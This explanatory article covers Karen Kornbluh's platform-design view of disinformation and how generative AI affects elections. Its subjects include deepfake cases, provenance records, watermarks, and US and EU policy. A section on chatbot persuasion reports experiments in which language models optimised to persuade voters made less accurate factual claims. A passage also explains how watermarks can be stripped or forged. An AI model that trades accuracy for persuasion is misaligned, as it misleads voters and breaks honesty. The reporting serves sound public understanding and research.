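# Karen Kornbluh on generative AI, elections and democratic resilience

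## Who is Karen Kornbluh, and what did she argue about platforms before generative AI?

Karen Kornbluh is an American technology-policy official and writer who traces online deception more to the design of social media platforms than to individual false posts. She negotiated early internet policies at the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator for broadcasting and telecoms, according to a speaker's biography, Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. She was policy director for Barack Obama when he was a senator, and later his ambassador to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, where she led work on the first global principles for internet policymaking. She then founded a programme on digital technology and democracy at the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a Washington institution that promotes transatlantic cooperation, where she developed her case about the platforms.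 After that she joined the White House as Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer. She must have started after 14 June 2024, when Mulligan (2024), in *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem*, still signed with that title, and she left in January 2025. While there, she also directed the National AI Office and led the implementation of President Biden's existing executive order on AI. She now teaches AI policy at Columbia University, according to her faculty page, Columbia SIPA's *Karen Kornbluh*.

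### Design, and who benefits

Disinformation is false information that people spread deliberately to do harm, while misinformation is false information spread without harmful intent. Kornbluh and Goldstein (2023), in the *Civic Information Handbook*, borrow this distinction from the researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, but complain that debates about disinformation tend to get stuck on whether a particular claim is true. They also want to ask who benefits, so they study coordinated deceptive campaigns, which are organised efforts to spread false or misleading information through a network of accounts, outlets and followers. Such a campaign has a central organiser, who frames the issue and sets goals, and supporters who pass the message on. Kornbluh and Goldstein count foreign states, scammers, candidates and companies protecting their business among the actors, along with sincere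 believers in conspiracy theories, who aren't lying but whose posts can still serve someone else's ends.

These campaigns exploit algorithmic amplification, in which a platform's automated ranking and recommendation systems show some posts to far more people than would otherwise see them. In *Disinformation, Radicalization, and Algorithmic Amplification*, an article for the legal site Just Security, Kornbluh (2022) described how an outlet picks out an anecdote that seems to confirm a theory about, say, voter fraud, which influencers and networks of users or bots then share. The platform's software, designed to keep people online, treats this activity as a sign of popularity and shows the post to people who never chose to follow any of the accounts involved. Incendiary material spreads furthest because it holds attention best. Advertisers also have an incentive to use it, because ads that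 draw more engagement cost less to run. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, reported that European politicians had complained that the system pushed them towards more extreme positions, because their substantive posts reached fewer people than their attacks on one another.

Much of the evidence comes from inside Facebook. Facebook staff created a test account for "Carol Smith", a fictional 41-year-old conservative mother from North Carolina, and within days the platform was recommending pages and groups related to the QAnon conspiracy theory. In an internal memo from August 2019, staff conceded that the platform's mechanics "are not neutral". During the 2020 election, troll farms in Eastern Europe ran Facebook's most popular pages for Christian and Black American content. Kornbluh and Goldstein report that those pages reached 140 million US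 users a month and that 75% of those users did not follow them, which is the figure most relevant to amplification.

Kornbluh likens judging posts one at a time, after they have spread, to a game of whack-a-mole. One video promoting a Covid conspiracy theory had reached more than 20 million viewers before all the major platforms took it down. When Facebook removed some of the "Stop the Steal" groups, which spread falsehoods about fraud in the 2020 election, organisers opened new ones under names such as "Stop the Fraud". Removal also raises fears of censorship, so platforms face a political backlash for using a method that she believes does not work.

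### Four steps and a frozen wind turbine

Kornbluh and Adrienne Goldstein, a GMF colleague, published the handbook in May 2023, with advice from researchers at the University of North Carolina. ChatGPT had been out for six months, but the handbook's cases come from social media in the preceding years.

They break a campaign into four steps, the first of which starts months or years before the organisers have a message to spread. The organisers first build an audience, often with harmless material such as cat pictures, or with websites that look like local newspapers. They then build a story around a grain of truth that this audience is inclined to believe. Next they "flood the zone" by having many accounts post the same thing across many platforms, partly so that the ranking software will treat the topic as popular, and partly because repetition makes a statement feel truer, even to people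 who know it is false. The last step is activation, in which the organisers ask followers to subscribe, answer a poll or turn up at a protest. Every new subscriber enlarges the audience for the next campaign.

The worked example is the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when large parts of the state lost power. Some wind turbines went offline, but failures at gas and coal plants caused two-thirds of the shortfall in generation. The story spread online that frozen turbines were to blame.

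In Kornbluh and Goldstein's account, the claim that frozen wind turbines caused the Texas outages spread through outlets that had built large followings on social media between 2016 and late 2020, including Breitbart, the Daily Wire, the Western Journal, Texas Scorecard and Fox News. A striking picture of a helicopter spraying hot water on a turbine accompanied the claim, but it dated from 2014 and showed Sweden. The Austin American-Statesman, a reputable local newspaper, reported on the frozen turbines on 14 February and set out the scope of the outages, but partisan outlets cited the article selectively. The Western Journal tried out different captions for a single article across its affiliated Facebook pages. The Daily Wire's official page and three of its leading influencers then shared the story, and Texas Scorecard bought Facebook ads that used frozen turbines to attract attention.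 The Lone Star Standard, one of more than 1,300 sites that political operatives run in the guise of local news, used the outages to recruit followers in Texas. The claim drew millions of views and interactions, and senior Texas officials and members of Congress repeated it. It drew blame away from an isolated electricity grid and from power sources that nobody had prepared for winter.

The case shows the limits of checking posts one at a time. The photograph was genuine, the newspaper article gave proper context on the scope of the outages, and some turbines had frozen, so a fact-checker would have found much that was misleading and less that was plainly false. The evidence for coordination is weaker. Kornbluh and Goldstein write that activists, industry and candidates worked together, but the actions they list would look much the same if each outlet had chased a story its readers liked.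 They also don't separate the effect of the ranking software from the effect of officials repeating the claim.

The handbook advises election officials, doctors and scientists to use the same four steps openly. Colorado, for instance, paid small-scale influencers to promote Covid vaccines, and the posts disclosed the payment. Some of the advice is borderline, such as the suggestion that civic groups might consider "Algospeak", the code words users adopt to get past automated moderation. Money is the larger difficulty. Kathryn Peters, who ran the North Carolina centre that advised on the handbook, told Hendrix (2023), in *Reading the Civic Information Handbook*, that county election offices in particular lack communications staff. Kornbluh and Goldstein concede that without policy changes, civic information may never beat well-funded falsehood.

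### What she wanted changed

Most of the policy changes go back to *Safeguarding Digital Democracy* (2020), a GMF roadmap that Kornbluh wrote with Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers. It starts from the obligations of older media. US broadcasters must name the sponsor of a political ad and keep a public file of who paid for it and how much. Newspapers adopted bylines, mastheads and a separation of news from opinion, which help readers judge what they are reading. Platforms took over much of the audience and advertising revenue without these obligations. In the internet's early years, companies negotiated codes of conduct with civil society, often under threat of regulation. Kornbluh and Goodman think this worked until a few companies came to control the flow of news.

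Their design proposals begin with defaults. "Dark patterns" are interfaces that manipulate users, such as a cookie notice with no button for refusing. Kornbluh and Goodman instead want "light patterns", such as labels that show who funds a news outlet and whether a video has been altered, and feeds that leave algorithmic recommendation off unless the user asks for it. They also want friction, or small delays that make sharing less automatic. Goldstein described one version to Hendrix, a "virality circuit breaker" that slows fast-spreading content until fact-checkers have looked at it. This brings back judging individual posts, but early enough to limit their spread.

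Kornbluh and Goodman want platforms to be transparent because outsiders cannot otherwise tell what a platform is doing. US investigators collect the flight recorder after a plane crash, but nobody can collect equivalent records after a disinformation campaign. The public knows the details of Russia's 2016 operation only because the Senate Intelligence Committee and Special Counsel Robert Mueller obtained the data. Kornbluh and Goodman would make platforms give researchers and regulators privacy-protected records of traffic and moderation decisions. For political advertising, they back the Honest Ads Act, a bill that would require platforms with at least 50 million monthly users to publish who bought each ad, what it cost and whom it targeted. They would add checks on the buyer's identity, like those banks make against money laundering, so that a front group could not hide its funders.

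On civil rights, they would extend to online businesses the rules that forbid hotels and restaurants from discriminating, and outlaw the use of online forums to trick or frighten people out of voting. They had in mind the precedent of Russia's Internet Research Agency. According to the Senate committee, 66% of the agency's Facebook ads contained terms related to race, and it aimed most of its location-based targeting at African Americans in major cities.

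The "PBS of the Internet" is named after the American public television service. A tax on platforms' advertising revenue would fund local journalism, fact-checking, voting information and non-commercial search and curation tools, and an independent non-profit would distribute the money. The tax would also make it more expensive to run a business that depends on collecting data and spreading material virally.

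Almost all of this requires Congress to act. By 2022 Kornbluh thought Congress would probably pass nothing, and she turned to consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can already enforce. If a company's terms of service promise to apply certain rules, but it quietly exempts 5.8 million prominent users, as the leaked documents suggested Facebook did, regulators can investigate the broken promise as a deceptive practice. A settlement could then require outside audits. An advantage of this approach is that regulators don't have to rule on what is true. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, although the same laws cover unfair practices as well as deceptive ones.

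### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress added to US communications law in 1996, shields platforms from liability for almost everything their users post and protects their freedom to moderate. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook. Donald Trump, as president, and Joe Biden, as a candidate, both threatened to cut the law back.

Kornbluh calls such reform "a blunt instrument", mostly because of what would happen in court. Removing immunity does not create an offence, and the First Amendment protects most speech on public questions, including falsehoods, so a plaintiff who sued over political disinformation would usually have no claim. Even where a user commits a crime online, the platform is liable only if the relevant statute also covers those who facilitate the crime or distribute the material. That leaves a few special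 cases, such as material aid to a designated terrorist organisation, and negligence suits, which would take years to produce clear guidance. Meanwhile, platforms might delete lawful speech to be safe, or do nothing until the courts ruled.

Kornbluh is open to some changes to the law. In 2020 she and Goodman suggested withdrawing immunity for paid advertisements and civil rights violations, and keeping the rest only for platforms that enforce a code of conduct negotiated with civil society. There is some tension in this proposal, because if losing immunity would expose a platform to few successful suits over disinformation, the threat of losing it can only work through other risks, such as defamation claims. By 2022 Kornbluh was proposing a voluntary code alongside any targeted reform.

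### Free speech and the evidence

Because ranking posts is a form of editing, opponents of design rules can argue that a law about ranking is a law about speech. The Supreme Court partly supported that view in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), where the majority treated a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression but left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Kornbluh's answer, which predates the ruling, is to regulate platforms' practices rather than content. Ad archives, data for researchers and a feed setting that users control fit that approach reasonably well, but Kornbluh and Goodman admit that limits on finely targeted political ads might conflict with the First Amendment.

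Other parts of the 2020 plan fit badly because they involve judgements about content. The proposed code would stop search results from favouring vaccine misinformation or climate disinformation, and would have platforms promote outlets that follow journalistic standards. Kornbluh and Goodman leave these judgements to companies and civil society because the Constitution restricts what government can do, but the arrangement is not entirely private if a company that rejects the code loses its legal immunity. Their examples of offending outlets also come mostly from the political right, an imbalance they acknowledge and think may not last. They argue that imposing similar obligations on similar companies would protect platforms from accusations of taking sides.

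How much harm the algorithms do is a separate dispute. A test account like Carol Smith's shows what the software recommends to a certain kind of user, but not how many real people accept the recommendations or whether those who do already held extreme views. Some of the research that Kornbluh and her co-authors cite suggests a smaller role for the algorithms. Kornbluh and Goodman accept Yochai Benkler and colleagues' finding that traditional media still mattered more than social media to political debate in 2016. They also quote a review for the Hewlett Foundation, which found that content usually depends on central broadcasters, the mass media or both to spread on a mass scale. According to a study in the handbook, bots were 40% of the most active Twitter accounts posting about climate change around the time of the US withdrawal from the Paris agreement, but only 15% of the most influential.

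They reply that stories which begin online often end up in traditional media, and that online deception erodes trust in other news. This is a fair answer to the objection that social media is too small a target, but it does not show that ranking software, rather than the people who post and share, turns anyone into an extremist. Facebook's own figures on "Stop the Steal" are consistent with either explanation. 0.3% of group members sent 30% of the invitations, which took both determined organisers and the tools Facebook gave them. Kornbluh promised only "a difference at the margins" from her 2022 proposals. Researchers would need the data she wanted platforms to release to tell the two causes apart.

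## What did she say about generative AI and elections, and what happened?

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced a mass public to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Kornbluh said little on the record about how it would affect elections before she entered government in 2024. The body of the *Civic Information Handbook*, from May 2023, does not discuss it. That year she joined Frances Haugen on a Milken Institute conference panel, *How Has the Digital Age Transformed Democracy and Civil Discourse?* (2023). The panel's published description covers disinformation, privacy and the duties of technology companies but does not mention AI. When Hendrix asked about the coming 2024 campaign in his interview on the handbook, Goldstein and Peters spoke for the project, and AI did not come up. Peters worried that the platforms were giving up the election policies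 they had built after 2016.

Her colleagues at the German Marshall Fund (GMF) said more, mostly about deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio, images or video of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Lindsay Gorman said context is "really important" in differentiating AI-generated images, according to the GMF's notice of a July 2023 press appearance. Rachael Dean Wilson, of the GMF's Alliance for Securing Democracy, thought AI could "supercharge everything" by making false audio and video that voters can't easily detect. She added that the effect on a vote would depend on timing, message and how people deployed the fake. David Levine and Louis Savoia, from the same programme, wrote about Slovakia.

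The technology team at the German Marshall Fund (GMF) also tracked election deepfakes. The GMF's *AI and Democracy* describes an effort to map consequential cases around the world in 2024, so that policymakers could see how often they occurred and with what impact. AllSides (2024), a news aggregator, carried news of the tracker's launch that October. The GMF's description does not name Kornbluh. A tracker like this can show where fakes appear and whom they target, but it can't measure how many votes they changed, and it misses any fake that nobody spotted.

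### What AI changes in a deceptive campaign

Kornbluh's case against the platforms is mostly about how they distribute content, so it matters whether AI changes how campaigns make their material or how that material reaches people.

The clearest change is in the cost of producing fakes. Convincing ones used to require a team with technical skill and money, according to Fortune (2024). AI also helps with the duller work of a campaign, such as filling a fake local newspaper with articles or wording the same message a hundred ways. According to GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network*, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation with links to Russian military intelligence, used AI to create a network of 100 fake news sites. It built its own server for AI tools so that foreign hosting companies would not notice. The US Treasury sanctioned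 the organisation for trying to interfere in the 2024 election.

American political operatives were already running far more imitation local news sites than that when Kornbluh and Goldstein wrote their handbook. Content was cheap to produce before generative AI, and attention was harder to get. Lower costs could still matter because of how platforms rank content. The Western Journal tried out a few captions, but a campaign with a language model could try thousands. If the platform then promotes whichever version holds attention best, cheap production makes its distribution system more useful to a deceiver. This reasoning fits Kornbluh's argument, but she did not make the point herself in these years.

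AI also affects how disinformation is produced. The Munich Security Conference notes that deceptively realistic AI-generated pictures and sound make it more convincing. How much this adds depends on how convincing a lie needs to be. The helicopter picture in the Texas case wasn't faked, and it worked well enough. Realism matters more in sexual deepfakes. Non-consensual pictures and videos of women make up an estimated 90% of all deepfakes, and people use them to harass women and push them out of politics. That harm doesn't require a large audience or a changed vote, so an analysis of viral spread will tend to miss it.

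A language model can write a different appeal for every voter on a list, but somebody still has to deliver each one, for example through targeted advertising or private messages. In 2020, Kornbluh and Goodman proposed limits on finely targeted political ads, which would restrict the first of these routes whether a person or a machine wrote the ad.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that dishonest people gain once everyone knows fakes exist, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump did this in August 2024, when he claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. This tactic works without anyone making or sharing a deepfake, so better moderation or slower sharing would do little to stop it.

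Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic experimentally in *The Liar's Dividend*. They showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the scandal came as a written report, but mostly failed when there was video. The experiments date from 2020 to 2022, when people had seen far fewer convincing fake videos, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

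### Slovakia and New Hampshire

In the days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, deepfakes of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, spread on social media. Levine and Savoia (2023), in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, describe one that the far-right Republika party posted, in which Šimečka seemed to announce that he would raise the price of beer. They were more worried by the best-known fake, an audio recording in which he and a journalist, Monika Tódová, appeared to plan to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. It came out two days before the vote, during the legally required quiet period, when it was hard for them to respond in the media.

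Progressive Slovakia came second, with about 18% of the vote to about 23% for Robert Fico's party, Smer, and some commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had swung. The result alone doesn't show that, because polls had already shown a close race. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, put more weight on the political setting than on the deepfake. Many Slovak voters already distrusted their institutions and were receptive to pro-Russian stories, and politicians helped spread such material. They also point to encrypted messaging apps, where outsiders can't easily see what is circulating.

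On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for one of Biden's rivals, admitted he was behind the call and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. The magician he hired to make the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

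Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, but his win is weak evidence of how many people stayed at home because of the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

Both cases are hard to explain mainly as a problem of recommendation software. The robocall went out by telephone to a list of numbers, so it didn't need an algorithm to promote it. The Slovak audio circulated on social media, but some of its spread was probably through private messages. Viral deepfakes in India's 2024 election, which showed film stars and other celebrities criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi, spread through WhatsApp as well as YouTube, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Distribution was decisive in all of these cases, as Kornbluh's framework would suggest,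 but changes to a public feed would have affected only part of it.

Unlike most political lies, the robocall also didn't need to change anyone's opinion. It gave false information about how voting works to people who already supported Biden. Kornbluh and Goldstein's work on civic information is most directly relevant here, because an election office that voters know and trust can correct a false instruction quickly. Without AI, Kramer could have used an impressionist to record the same message, but he would have had to find one.

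### Did AI change the 2024 elections?

Predictions for 2024 were often dramatic, but several groups were more restrained at the time. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, called AI "an amplifier of threats rather than a new root cause" in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) was closer still to Kornbluh's view, arguing that the leading technological threat to that year's elections was the distribution of false and hateful material on social media, and that the creation of content with AI was secondary.

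There was plenty of AI content. Russian operatives made deepfakes of Harris, and the Brennan Center reports that Elon Musk shared a widely circulated video that falsely attributed inflammatory remarks to her. A former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia helped produce fabricated videos, including one that falsely accused her running mate, Tim Walz, of assault. Trump reposted a fake image of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him, while Democrats posted fake photographs of Trump under arrest, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) records. In several of these cases, much of the audience came from a famous person sharing the content. The Swift image may have backfired, because when Swift endorsed Harris that September, she gave it as one of her reasons for making her views public.

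Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) make the fullest sceptical case in *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections, and had made much of this argument in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. In their view, more false content doesn't mean that people will consume more of it, because they already have far more to read and watch than they have time for, and the small minority who seek out misinformation can easily find it. Better fakes add little when cruder ones already satisfy the people who want to believe them. Personalised messages have had only modest effects in political campaigns, and a campaign first needs good data on voters and then their attention. People's votes depend much more on their circumstances, culture and existing loyalties than on anything AI shows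 them.

The available counts mostly support them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Meta has an interest in a low number, and fact-checkers can't rate fakes they don't recognise. Those objections apply less to *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which examined political uses of AI from a database collected by the magazine WIRED and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns had used AI to translate a speech, for example. Where someone did mean to deceive, Kapoor and Narayanan thought conventional editing or a hired actor could usually have achieved the same result at modest cost.

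Simon and Altay see the alarm as part of a long "cycle of technology panics", and they worry that it distracts from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement. Kornbluh could agree with much of this, since her argument has never depended on AI being the root cause. But the argument about persuasion also applies to her own subject, algorithmic amplification. If voters rarely change their minds because of what they see online, and false stories mostly reach people who already want them, then amplification probably has a smaller effect on elections than her account implies. She could point instead to harms other than persuasion, such as harassment of election workers, false voting instructions like those in New Hampshire, and recruitment, which the last step of the handbook's campaign model describes.

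Others reply that the sceptics are looking at too short a period. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, said the risk was more "a cancer than a heart attack". It said AI would make familiar threats more common in the short run, and over time would add paranoia to societies that already lacked trust. The National Endowment for Democracy (2024) thought the deeper damage might come outside elections, as citizens lose trust in what they see online or in democracy itself.

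This is plausible, and the experiments on the liar's dividend show one way it could happen, but it is very hard to test. Trust in the news and in government had been falling in the United States for decades before ChatGPT, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence that AI was to blame. Researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and find that those who saw more fakes, or more warnings about fakes, lost more trust. If hearing about deepfakes makes people doubt genuine footage, trackers and alarmed press coverage could add to the harm they describe.

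### Chatbots that argue

Most of this debate is about AI-generated pictures and posts. Chatbots can also argue with voters directly, and the results of experiments on this are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' view.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, ran three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The model built for maximum persuasion moved opinion by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with a control group. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference, which supports Simon and Altay on that point. The models were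 most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

Support for a candidate is usually harder to shift than an opinion on a policy. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for Harris or for Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for video advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by around 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks, although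 those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

These are large effects for political communication, and they count against the view that AI can't persuade people who disagree with it. They don't show that AI has swung an election. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, which most voters would not give to a campaign's bot. A shift of a few points on a scale of support may also not change a vote. For now, distribution remains the obstacle. It would be much smaller if the persuasion came from an assistant people already consulted every day, because the company running it would control both the argument and access to the audience. Kornbluh's 2020 proposals don't fit that case well because they dealt with platforms that rank what other people post.

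### Towards the 2026 midterms

By the next US election cycle, political parties were using deepfakes under their own names. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying "every day gets better for us" about the government shutdown. He had said those words to a reporter, but no such footage existed. A small label disclosed the use of AI.

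The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), an April article on the midterm campaign, notes that most state laws on election deepfakes only require this kind of disclosure and don't limit the use of AI. The Schumer video was labelled but could still leave viewers thinking they had watched him gloat. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the magazine that legislators would always be "addressing yesterday's problems". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wanted the platforms to renew the election commitments they made in 2024 and to help voters recognise AI-generated content.

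## How would provenance, disclosure and international coordination work?

Kornbluh's published case for labelling altered video and audio is based on one of the "light patterns" that she and Goodman proposed in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Their roadmap, the German Marshall Fund's *Safeguarding Democracy Against Disinformation*, also recommends public investment in detecting fakes and authenticating real material, perhaps through the Pentagon's research agency. It doesn't specify a technology, and the companies and civil society would decide in their code of conduct whether platforms should penalise deepfakes and how. The penalty might be less amplification, removal or a ban from advertising.

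Disclosure in the roadmap mostly means saying who paid. Kornbluh and Goodman would extend public ad archives to cover posts that influencers are paid to make for candidates. This is separate from labeling AI content, and one can be useful where the other is not. The publisher of the Schumer deepfake was already known, so viewers needed an AI label rather than funding disclosure. The sites posing as local newspapers in the Texas case had no AI to declare, but their readers would have gained a lot from knowing who funded them.

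Her more recent writing on AI covers other subjects. Neither her May 2026 column for the Financial Times nor the post that launched her newsletter that November mentions labels or provenance, which is a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. But the German Marshall Fund says it worked with Canada's public broadcaster on the first use of such records in major media coverage of an election, in Mexico in 2024. According to its *Technology and Innovation* page, it launched a repository for this work in January 2025. Kornbluh was then in her last days at the White House.

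### One video, from camera to feed

The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records appear to users as "Content Credentials". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, demonstrated the idea at its event *We Hold These Truths*. A staff member took photographs there for the CSIS website, where an icon would let visitors trace each picture back to the camera.

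Suppose a candidate for governor speaks at a county fair and a campaign worker films the speech with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file and changes if anyone alters a single frame. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Other people can use software to check the signature without having the key.

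An editor later cuts the speech to 40 seconds and uses an AI tool to add a Spanish voice-over. If the editing program supports the standard, it writes a new record that lists these changes, includes the hash of the new file and links back to the camera's record. The program then signs the new record with its own key.

When the campaign uploads the video, the platform computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the latest record. It also checks that each signature belongs to a company or device it trusts. If everything matches, it shows an icon that viewers can tap to read that a camera recorded the speech, someone shortened it and AI produced the Spanish audio. If an opponent later splices in a sentence using ordinary software, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. But the opponent can also delete the record, leaving a video without one, like most videos online.

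The signatures authenticate the file's history, not what the candidate said. The record shows that the editor shortened the speech, but not whether the cut changed its meaning. A camera that signs its footage would produce a valid record even if it filmed a deepfake playing on a screen.

Provenance would help more against old pictures that people pass off as new. The helicopter photograph in the Texas case was genuine, so a deepfake detector would not have flagged it. A signed record showing that it was taken in Sweden in 2014 would have exposed the trick to anyone who looked, although few if any cameras made such records then.

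### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that an AI developer builds into a model's output so that software can later recognise it as machine-made. An image generator can shift the colours of many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a language model can slightly favour certain words. Software designed to detect the pattern can then check for it. In the campaign video, the Spanish voice-over might contain a watermark, but the original footage would not.

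A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive some copying that would strip an attached record, but it contains much less information. A video without a watermark may be genuine, or it may come from a tool that doesn't add one.

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, says watermarks are easy to use at scale but also easy to manipulate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* explains that developers who build on someone else's model can usually remove a watermark embedded in it, and that bad actors can add fake watermarks that fool many detectors. A politician caught on camera could exploit the liar's dividend by having a fake watermark added to the real recording, then citing a detector's result as evidence that it was AI-generated.

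### Where the labels fail

Provenance records often don't reach the viewer. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* notes that taking a screenshot or recording a screen with a phone is enough to lose them. Platforms also lose or ignore them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight large platforms, with its Content Credentials attached. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it. The test used only one video, but it was an easy case, because a major AI company had marked the file and nobody had tried to hide its origin.

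Deceivers can also choose tools that add no mark. An American company's promise to watermark its products would not have affected the Moscow organisation that ran its AI tools on its own server. Brookings warns that people may mistake unmarked AI output for human work. That risk grows if labels become common, because viewers may treat a missing label as a sign that something is real.

Most genuine footage has no signed record, including almost everything filmed on older phones. If voters learn to distrust whatever lacks one, a professional campaign will look more credible than a bystander who filmed trouble at a polling station. The bystander may also have good reasons not to attach a time, place or device to the file. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* describes a meeting where experts discussed this trade-off between privacy and transparency. Labels can also be wrong. In 2024 Meta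 put "Made with AI" on real photographs that photographers had only retouched, and changed the wording to "AI info" after complaints.

Even an accurate label that people read may have little effect. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments. One group saw the text labeled as written by an AI, another saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and a third saw no label. Nearly all of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments were about equally persuasive in every group. That may be reasonable, since a good argument doesn't get worse because a machine wrote it. But it means an AI label offers little protection against the persuasive chatbots, whose users already knew they were talking to a machine. A label on a deepfake is more informative, because viewers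 learn from it that the event may never have happened.

### What the Biden administration did

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed synthetic media through what the government itself bought and published. It told the Commerce Department to report on ways to authenticate content, track its provenance, watermark AI output and detect fakes. Guidance would follow, and the White House budget office would then tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they published. The order did not require private companies to label anything. Fortune (2023) reported that Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, told a conference that citizens should be able to check that an official image or video really came from their government. Another adviser, Ben Buchanan, told Scripps News that labelling "non-AI content" also mattered.

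By the order's first anniversary, Commerce had submitted its report, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards laboratory, had opened a challenge to develop detection methods, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). NIST published the final report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, on 20 November 2024 (Inside Government Contracts, *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order*, 2024). The report surveys the available techniques and is not binding.

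Kornbluh was in office when the report came out, but she led the implementation of the whole order, which also covered subjects from national security to employment. The synthetic-media work is therefore the administration's policy and poor evidence of her own views on provenance.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The instructions on labelling government media were not due until the middle of that year, so the part of the order that would have changed what citizens saw never took effect. NIST's report was never legally binding and can still be used as a technical reference. A Pentagon pilot was required by statute, which a president can't revoke by executive order. New America's *Byting Back* explains that Senator Gary Peters had secured a clause in the 2024 defence act requiring the department to test content standards on its own media.

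Trump's AI plan of July 2025 addresses fakes more narrowly. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* quotes one of its headings, on combating synthetic media "in the Legal System", where the concern is forged evidence. When Kornbluh (2026) criticised the reversal of Biden's order in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, she cited the loss of progress on testing AI models but didn't mention labels.

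### A pledge for one election year

In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. It covered AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. The companies promised to work on provenance and watermarking, try to detect such material on their services and tell the public what they were doing. The accord ran to the end of 2024. It did not ban deceptive fakes or set any targets or penalties.

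Several signatories did act. OpenAI attached Content Credentials to its images and said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main US candidates in the month before the election. TikTok began reading credentials on uploads and automatically labeling the posts. X had also signed, but its owner, Elon Musk, shared the altered Harris video without mentioning that its maker had called it a parody.

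The accord's effect is hard to judge because companies chose what to report and some had planned these steps anyway. Kornbluh and Goodman wanted any new code of conduct to be monitored by outsiders and backed by a regulator, and the accord had neither safeguard. The policy paper *Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* goes further than their roadmap, urging governments to require watermarks or other provenance tools and to ban the use of AI to impersonate real people.

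### Europe's version

The European Union has put much of this into law. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks to elections, submit to independent audits, keep a public archive of ads, give approved researchers access to data and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The law lists clear marking of deepfakes among its measures for reducing risk. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Apart from the tax on advertising, this is close to what Kornbluh and Goodman asked Congress to do in 2020.

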